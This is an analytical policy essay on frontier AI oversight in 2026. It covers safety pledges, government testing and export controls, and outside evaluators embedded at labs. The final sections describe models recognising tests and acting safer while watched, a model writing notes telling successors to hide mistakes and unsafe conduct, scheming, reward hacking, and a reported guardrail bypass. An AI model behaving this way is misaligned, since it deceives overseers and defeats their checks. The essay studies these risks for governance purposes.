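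### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original policy paired levels of capability with required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. It kept the existing safeguards but moved some of the hardest future ones, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them have strong safeguards that it has yet to match.

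Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Governments had also moved slowly, and a company probably could not reach the strictest level of security without state help. Anthropic's main argument, however, was that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine the pace of development.

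Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force a costly pause. They disliked the change at first but came to think it better than keeping a promise the company would not honour. They still expect it to make the release of a dangerously risky model more likely, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return. The blogger thezvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and says the new policy replaces firm barriers to release with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable.

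The argument from competition is a good reason for a law that binds every developer, but a poor one for a single company to go ahead, because all of its rivals can use it too. If five developers each believe that holding back would reduce the total risk by only a tenth, all five will release and sincerely give that explanation.

It is also unclear how firm the old pledge was. A footnote in the second version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people easily got the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

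Two narrower changes deserve more attention because of their timing. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its next security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, and it activated that standard the same month. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

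Anthropic had an argument for each change. It said that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risks in question, and it had already published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Neither change proves bad faith, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company raised a threshold because the old one was wrong or because a model was about to cross it. It would help to hold each model to the thresholds in force when its testing began and apply a weaker standard only to the next model, but California's SB 53 does not require this.

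In November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model to January and paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*; Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). This complicates the critics' case, because Anthropic held back even though it had dropped its promise to pause and its rivals had made no similar promise. But no rule required it to hold back, so Anthropic alone will decide in January whether its safeguards have improved enough.

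Laws such as SB 53 also seem to have encouraged developers to write two sets of commitments. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises this framework for containing no binding provisions on internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and EU law, covers released models and only "in some cases" those the company uses internally. A regulator may therefore be able to enforce only the less ambitious of a company's two sets of commitments.

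### Scoring companies on their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric and public evidence to score how well 16 companies had met eight commitments made to the Biden administration from 2023 onward. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

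A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent security that said nothing about it would score the same as a company with none. This is a reasonable way to score a public commitment, because outsiders cannot rely on safeguards they cannot see, but the figures do not measure how well developers guard their models.

For its *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 33 indicators in six areas and asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Meta and xAI received a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek an F. No company received more than a D for its plans to prevent the loss of control over very advanced AI. The institute also asked companies for specific changes. For example, it asked Google DeepMind to publish its full whistleblowing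 policy, as OpenAI had, and to publish test results for models without their safety guardrails. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the severity of the grades.

Scoring companies on their own promises can reward them for promising less. If Larkfield keeps seven of ten demanding promises, it scores 70%, while a rival that makes two easy promises gets 100% for keeping them. The White House study largely avoids this problem because the companies signed similar commitments, and the index avoids it by using the same indicators for every company. A study that scored each developer against that developer's own framework would have the problem, and might have given Anthropic a better mark for dropping its pledge than for breaking it.

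### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is one page long. The National Law Review describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways.
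2. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

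The fourth layer could be valuable. Direct access to independent directors might have helped the Boeing representative who questioned MCAS, but Enron's independent directors did not prevent its collapse. The accord doesn't specify what the committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

The accord appoints no regulator and sets no penalties. It doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be, what the auditor should test or whether anyone outside the company sees the result. Larkfield could comply by hiring a friendly firm for a week and giving the report to three directors. The third layer is also narrow, because an auditor who asks whether controls work "as intended" judges them against the company's own intentions. That is closer to the job of the FRONTIER Act's compliance auditor than to that of its IVO, which would have to judge whether the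 safeguards were good enough.

Even so, the accord commits the leading American developers, at least publicly, to outside assessment, and it says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord but warned that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

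### Whose terms the assessors work on

The accord does not specify what an outside assessor would do, but the developers described three possible functions in the Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 account. Third parties can check the developer's own work (confirmation), for example by rerunning tests whose results fell close to a danger threshold. They can use their own methods or try to break the safeguards (robustness assessment). They can also provide expertise the developer lacks (supplementation).

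Supplementation is useful, but it isn't a check on the developer. A biologist who helps Larkfield design its tests for L4 is working for Larkfield. The Forum acknowledges the limits of the other two. It notes that documents describe how a company meant its safeguards to work, so a reviewer who only reads documents can miss how the safeguards perform in practice. It also holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal processes, and that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, an amount the developer decides.

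OpenAI went further in September 2026, saying it wants assessors to examine its safety cases, according to *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, built from specific claims that evidence can test. The assessors would cover training and internal use as well as release. They would check whether the evidence supports the claims, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether the training methods reward deception. OpenAI also wants assessors to test its safeguards with partial knowledge of how those safeguards work.

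This covers much of what an auditor should ask, but the developer still chooses the claims. Suppose Larkfield claims that L4's safeguards stop 95% of attempts by untrained users to get help with a weapon. An assessor might confirm that figure even though the main danger is that someone steals the model and removes the safeguards. OpenAI's requirement that each claim include its assumptions and limits would make such an omission easier to notice, but an assessor also needs the freedom to report on risks that no claim covers.

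Under the same principles, developers would have time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could request redactions. Some delay is sensible, since publishing a working way around L4's biological safeguards before the developer had fixed it would help anyone who wanted to use it. The delay needs a limit, though, and the assessor should be able to refuse requests for redaction.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that includes METR, has written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Evaluators can cite these minimums when a developer offers less. The developers' documents cover the same three subjects but mostly let the developer decide how much of each to provide. The developers' Forum, for instance, calls for assessors to have "appropriate" access, which could mean two days or two months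 with L4.

AEF-1 cannot make a developer accept its conditions. An evaluator can refuse to work without them, but if a less demanding rival takes the job, the evaluator loses a client and achieves nothing. New York's garages show how easily such competition leads to leniency. The standard would be much stronger if every capable evaluator followed it, or if a regulator refused to count evaluations that fell below it. Evaluators could also use such a standard to keep out new competitors, so a regulator should examine the conditions before adopting them.

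### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of government

Anthropic and OpenAI both now want the law to require outside assessment, but they disagree about how much power it should carry. According to Fathom's comparison of their mid-2026 proposals, Anthropic wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to define what counts as safe enough. It also supported licensing and pooled funding for evaluators, with safeguards against developers shopping for lenient ones. OpenAI would have let developers hire their own auditors and had CAISI set only the audit methods. Fathom prefers Anthropic's approach, as expected of a group that promotes licensed verification, but the evidence from Gujarat and New York also supports that approach on the choice of auditor.

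OpenAI has since moved closer to compulsory oversight. On 9 September, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements. He also backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate of this kind. It has not endorsed the whole bill, which would also give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend a model. OpenAI's own blueprint gave government an advisory role, so its support for audits does not imply support for letting government block a release.

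*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out Anthropic's principles for a federal law. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a model's commercial release, or even its internal training and use, if the risk was unacceptable. Evaluators with access similar to an employee's would work inside each company. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. InfoCom notes that the waiting period Anthropic plans to try out on itself is only 14 days. States could set stricter rules, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm.

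A leaked bill that Anthropic drafted earlier for Congress is a reason to wait for the legal text. Calvin objected that the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Amodei replied at length, and the November principles oppose broad preemption. Whether the principles differ in practice from the leaked draft will depend on what evidence a regulator would need to act.

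*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the principles were poorly received outside Anthropic. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Others thought Amodei had offered government too much power.

### Who should write the standard

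Developers see new risks first, and governments have drawn on their work. Williams and Freund list California's, New York's and the EU's rules among those that build on company frameworks. Developers can also revise a standard quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days just to write the rules for licensing IVOs. Some of Anthropic's revisions made the policy stricter, including the one that gave its trust a say over external reviewers.

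Because developers can change their own standards quickly, they can also loosen one when it becomes inconvenient, and the people who approve the change usually own shares in the company. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Anthropic's own CEO, Dario Amodei, warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

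Smaller companies have a different complaint. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An audit at the lowest assurance level might cost $300,000 to $600,000, which would be 15% to 30% of revenue for a start-up with sales of $2 million, but at most 0.003% for Larkfield. Most of the laws and bills exempt small companies from their heaviest duties, which answers much of this objection. The objection could apply again if hospitals and banks began to demand the same certificates from every supplier, or if the accord's signatories wrote standards around methods that only they could afford.

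Developers' knowledge gives them a strong claim to propose the tests, but a much weaker one to decide how much risk is acceptable. Larkfield's engineers know better than any official how to measure whether L4 can help an untrained person make a weapon, but they have no special insight into how much of that risk the public should have to bear. Anthropic nearly concedes this in its own policy, where it concludes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and determine which safety arguments are adequate.

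## Governments as testers and gatekeepers

A government could test frontier models itself and decide whether they can be released, so that developers don't decide alone how much risk the public bears. Britain and the United States have tested frontier models for several years with the developers' consent. In June 2026 the US government went beyond testing when it made Anthropic withdraw a model that customers were already using and got OpenAI to limit the release of another. It did not publish the standard it applied in either case.

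### Two testing institutes

British ministers set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023, within the government's technology department. It has no statutory powers, so it cannot demand a model or stop a release, and it tests by agreement with developers. This can limit its access. Stein and colleagues cite a 2024 Politico article, from the institute's early months, which reported that the big technology companies were cooperating little. The institute has since tested many leading models before release. It publishes much of what it finds, including findings that are awkward for developers, such as an OpenAI model carrying out simulated attacks that nobody had asked for.

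The American counterpart, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. It started under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. Its agreements with developers are also voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says they cover pre-release testing for national security risks, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, doubts that CAISI is independent of these companies, because it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

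CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press; no permanent director |
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision, no statute | Executive decision, no statute |
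| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement |
| Publications | Test results, research, free testing software | Model assessments, until officials stopped them in June 2026 |
| Power over release | None | None, though other officials have used export law |

The White House forced out a new CAISI director, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. In May, the White House made CAISI take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report.

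Accounts differ on how much work CAISI could still do. Dean Ball, the policy writer who argued for private governance of AI, wrote that its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of this period and could not talk to other agencies. The Journal's sources said that CAISI was still testing models and coordinating with agencies, and had stopped only its public work. On either account, the main civilian body experienced in testing frontier models lost influence just as the government began restricting those models.

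### A voluntary order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had shelved a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design two things.

1. A classified process would measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
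2. A voluntary framework would let developers ask whether a model counted. They could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

If Larkfield took part, it would hand over L4 without knowing what score would make it a covered model. The government could study L4 for a month, and some banks and power companies might then get early access to repair weaknesses in their own systems. But the process measures only hacking ability, so if L4 were poor at hacking but very good at helping people make biological weapons, it would not be a covered model.

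The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that classified criteria skip the public comment that federal standards usually go through. It also expects a voluntary scheme to become an obligation once most companies join, because those that stay out will look reckless. A&O Shearman (2026), another law firm, notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model could give a company a valuable lead over competitors.

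Some secrecy makes sense. If the NSA published its hacking tests, attackers would learn which weaknesses it worries about, and developers could train their models to do badly on those tests. But the NSA could keep the tests secret and still publish which abilities it tests for, what threshold it uses, and what happens to a model that reaches it.

The order also contains a promise that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. That promise applies only to the section itself and does not limit the government's other legal powers, and another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers.

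### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5, was so good at hacking that the company had not released it widely. Fable 5 was a similar model with extra guardrails that passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. On 12 June, Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, could use either model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, and that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

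Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the move the first known American use of export controls of this kind. It is doubtful that the act covers access to an AI model, and no court has settled the question.

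The government acted because a trusted partner had told it about a way around Fable's guardrails that gave users the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. In the Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a repost of unclear origin, unnamed officials said they then checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and that Amodei wanted more time and information. If this is accurate, the government tried persuasion before it used the law.

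Anthropic answered that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Even if that is true, the government could still be right, because the same weakness matters more in a model that can do more damage, and officials thought Mythos was unusually dangerous.

A short halt can also cost little compared with the harm it might prevent. If L4 earned Larkfield $500 million a month, an 18-day suspension would cost about $300 million. The suspension would be worth imposing if it lowered the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. Officials with good evidence of a serious flaw could easily justify that decision. But nobody outside the government and Anthropic can judge whether officials had such evidence, because neither has published it.

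Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. He announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The public could use Fable again, but only vetted American organisations got access to Mythos 5, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

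In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Licensing without a rulebook

While Fable was still unavailable, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of partners that the administration had approved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 26 June that the company would do so before making the model more widely available. OpenAI added that it did not want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default".

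When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that its voluntary testing would really be compulsory licensing. In *What Should Be Done*, a late-June essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he wrote that events had proved him right. He said one major problem was that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence, and he thought that included the administration. He expected it to refuse every request for a general release until it had a standard.

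Ball has ties to OpenAI, though the essay carries a notice that it does not represent the company's views. OpenAI had an obvious interest in ending the restrictions, which is a reason to discount his account somewhat. But he had also worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, and he agreed with the administration that the dangers were serious. He mainly blamed officials and allies who had dismissed those dangers over the previous year, leaving the government to improvise when a dangerous model arrived.

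Ball also saw drawbacks that the government might overlook. Developers recover much of the cost of a model in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. They also learn how to improve their guardrails by watching how the public uses a model, which they cannot do while it is restricted. If only the government and a hundred large companies have the best models, he fears that people who are already powerful will use them in ways the public cannot see.

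Ball's description is literally accurate in the Fable case, where Anthropic needed a licence, though only for foreign users. OpenAI received only a request, but it had watched Anthropic lose its two best models two weeks earlier and had good reason not to test whether it could decline. Ball's prediction about refusals failed within days, when Lutnick cleared Fable 5. That does little to help the government, because Lutnick published no standard, so another developer still couldn't tell what it would need to do to be cleared.

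### Since June

CAISI has not recovered. Its next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of its parent institute has run it since. In August, members of Congress started asking why it had stopped publishing. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think the connection might bring it more money and attention.

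Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Clayton is a former head of the SEC with no background in the technology industry. The other members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to assess AI's risks, examine existing laws and recommend responses, which would put its deadline around the start of February 2027.

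The new force might publish the criteria that were missing in June, but its charter sets competing goals of dealing with AI threats and avoiding overregulation. Clayton has rejected a pause in development and thinks existing consumer protection and product liability laws can handle many of the harms. The administration has not explained how it will check whether companies keep the promises they made in the White House Accord.

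### Which tests the state should do

Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part in the most safety-critical AI tests. They identify these tests by looking for severe risks, sensitive information, poorly understood risks, and company claims that are expensive to verify. They then ask who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. A government can review the cybersecurity of a limited number of nuclear plants but could never test every model of radio device, so private laboratories do most of that testing.

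A private evaluator could run standard benchmarks on L4, since these only require sending the model questions and scoring its answers. Private auditors could also check whether Larkfield's board receives the company's safety reports, since auditors in other industries already do similar work. But government testers, or experts they appoint, should examine L4's internal workings for signs that it could help someone make a biological weapon, because the results could be useful to an attacker and a mistake could kill people who never used the model.

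They estimate that a single threat might need up to a dozen auditors. A public body that followed four threats at five developers, with a separate team of 12 for each combination, would need 240 people, which is consistent with their overall estimate of hundreds. At $250,000 a year per person, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 people, or about three teams, with nothing left for computing. The British institute's technical staff could fill about eight teams. The estimate is rough, and it was scaled to an American industry that was worth $25 billion in 2024 and is much larger now.

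A public AI auditor would need technical expertise as well as enough staff. Stein and colleagues think it would need a depth of expertise similar to that of the US Food and Drug Administration, where more than 70% of the people on auditing teams are technical specialists. Ball wrote in June that he knew of nobody in the Trump administration with experience in frontier AI. Stein and colleagues suggest that a government could borrow experts from universities and companies, but the Burns episode is likely to discourage people at Anthropic from applying.

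Their scheme also assumes that public bodies are the most independent auditors, partly because the public can scrutinise them. They call this an idealisation, and the American events show why that caveat matters, since the public cannot scrutinise a testing body that has stopped publishing its results.

### Customer, promoter, spy and judge

A government can have as many conflicts of interest as a private auditor, though they usually involve power more than fees. For example, it both buys and tests AI. The Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic early in 2026 after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and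 one federal judge suspended the label, but an appeals court refused to. In September, Michael said the label still applied, shortly after Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

A few months before the government judged Fable's safeguards too weak in June, it had punished Anthropic for keeping other safeguards that it considered too strong. Nothing published shows that the Fable order was revenge, and the restrictions on OpenAI suggest that officials were worried about dangerous models in general. But a company in Anthropic's position cannot be sure of the motive, and it might loosen its military safeguards to get a civilian model approved. Michael now sits on the group that will recommend how the government should respond to AI risks.

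The government also wants American AI companies to win. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). He has also said that the government will promote AI and safety together, as it did with aviation. That example is awkward because the FAA both promoted and regulated air travel until 1996, when Congress removed most of its legal duty to promote it after the ValuJet crash. Congress had already broken up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, creating the NRC, partly because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The SEC, Clayton's other example, still combines both aims, so the combination does not always fail, but the SEC has its own statute and publishes its rules.

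The NSA has a different conflict of interest. It protects American computers but also breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown software flaws helps with both jobs. Under the June order, it could have such a model for up to 30 days before the companies that need to repair those flaws get it. The order says developers' models should have protections against improper use, but leaves the details to negotiation. The agency might be tempted to ask for more time with a model, or to keep quiet about a flaw it wanted to exploit.

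The same few officials accused Anthropic, judged it and negotiated the terms of its release. Lutnick, who runs a department whose purpose is to help American business, signed the order, took part in the talks and announced the approval. The FRONTIER Act would give his office more power over frontier models, but it would at least require the Secretary to justify a suspension at a prompt hearing, which Anthropic did not get in June.

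### What a state can do that nobody else can

None of this is a good reason to leave the work to private evaluators, who cannot compel anybody. If Larkfield refuses to show L4 to an evaluator, the evaluator can only complain. A government can make refusal illegal, as the European Commission's new powers do. A private auditor also could not have taken Fable 5 off the market over Anthropic's objections. Anthropic may have been right about the jailbreak, but a system in which no outsider could ever overrule a developer would fail in the cases that matter most.

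Some information about threats is also secret. A tester can't tell whether L4's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct without knowing how to build one, and governments rightly limit that knowledge to people with security clearance. Intelligence agencies may also know that a hostile group is trying to use a particular model. A private evaluator could use this information only if the government cleared its staff, which would make the evaluator partly dependent on the government.

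Unlike an auditor, a government also answers to voters. Kessler had to explain the Fable decision to a congressional committee within weeks, while Larkfield's auditor might never have to explain anything in public. But Congress can only question decisions it knows about. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that officials should publicly explain and justify such decisions but are not doing so.

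A government can keep particular tests secret and still be open about the rules. A law could require it to publish the grounds for stopping a release, tell the developer within a few days why it stopped one, and let a court review those reasons in private. The law could also put the testers in a body separate from the officials who buy and promote AI, with a director whom the White House could dismiss only for misconduct. Similar limits would be useful in Britain, where ministers also promote AI and could change or close their institute without asking Parliament.

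Such a law would not provide the staff to carry out the tests. Until CAISI has more than a few testing teams, private evaluators will do most of the outside testing of American models, and developers can grant, limit or end their access.

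## Outside evaluators inside the companies: access, money and publication

Private evaluators usually see a frontier model only shortly before customers do. Some have had more than 20 working days with a model before its release, some less than a week, and some no time. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving evaluators desks in their offices and access to training records and unreleased models. No law required this, so the terms are a good guide to what a developer will concede voluntarily.

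### Before the model is finished

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave more safely during the test. Apollo Research (2026) calls this "evaluation awareness" and warns that a deceptive model could look harmless to evaluators and act differently afterwards. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one model in ten is deceptive and that a test never flags an honest one. If the test catches 80% of deceptive models, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being deceptive. If deceptive models usually recognise the test and it catches only 10% of them, a pass lowers that chance only from 10% to about 9%.

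Apollo therefore wants evaluators to examine how a developer trained the model as well as how the finished model behaves. OpenAI has published an example of what they might find. Partway through training, GPT-5.6 Sol started to write notes with instructions for later models to conceal mistakes and unsafe conduct from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An outsider who tested only the finished model might never have learned of this.

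Developers also use models internally before releasing them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three models Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 were still unreleased in early November. If one of them had misbehaved inside the company, a test just before its release would have come too late.

Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than any outsider could. But it argues that detecting "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developer, takes different skills from building models. It says an evaluator can develop those skills by working with several developers. This only works if outside review of training becomes normal across the industry. Apollo also suggests that an evaluator could read a developer's secret records and publish only its conclusion.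 That would protect the secrets but leave the public relying heavily on the evaluator's judgement and honesty.

### Three tiers at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company fears that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but it says it will generally try to share them when a question requires it.

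METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

Anthropic had wanted more control than this. Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought a large say over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a reprinted Reuters story. METR, which is apparently well known enough to bargain with developers, had publicly proposed the day before the announcement that they allow private interviews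 with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

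Some control over a review of biological weapons is sensible, because careless publication could help somebody make one. But Anthropic could remove dangerous details without having the power to block the whole review. The company has also said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. This may not influence SecureBio, but it gives SecureBio a reason to be lenient.

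Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though he would rather have the six than nobody. Whatever the team's size, METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

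### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and will assess four claims about "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to work against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
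4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample intermediate versions of the model and read OpenAI's monitoring records. METR will set its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle to a second assessment, which would examine how well the company's monitoring catches bad behaviour.

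Apollo's and METR's assignments complement each other. An evaluator that checks a list of claims can miss a danger that isn't on it. METR can look for failures that OpenAI's own tests overlooked, but only in the run that OpenAI agreed to open.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review the tests that OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists Transluce's conditions, which are unusually specific and include limits that readers of its findings would need to know about.

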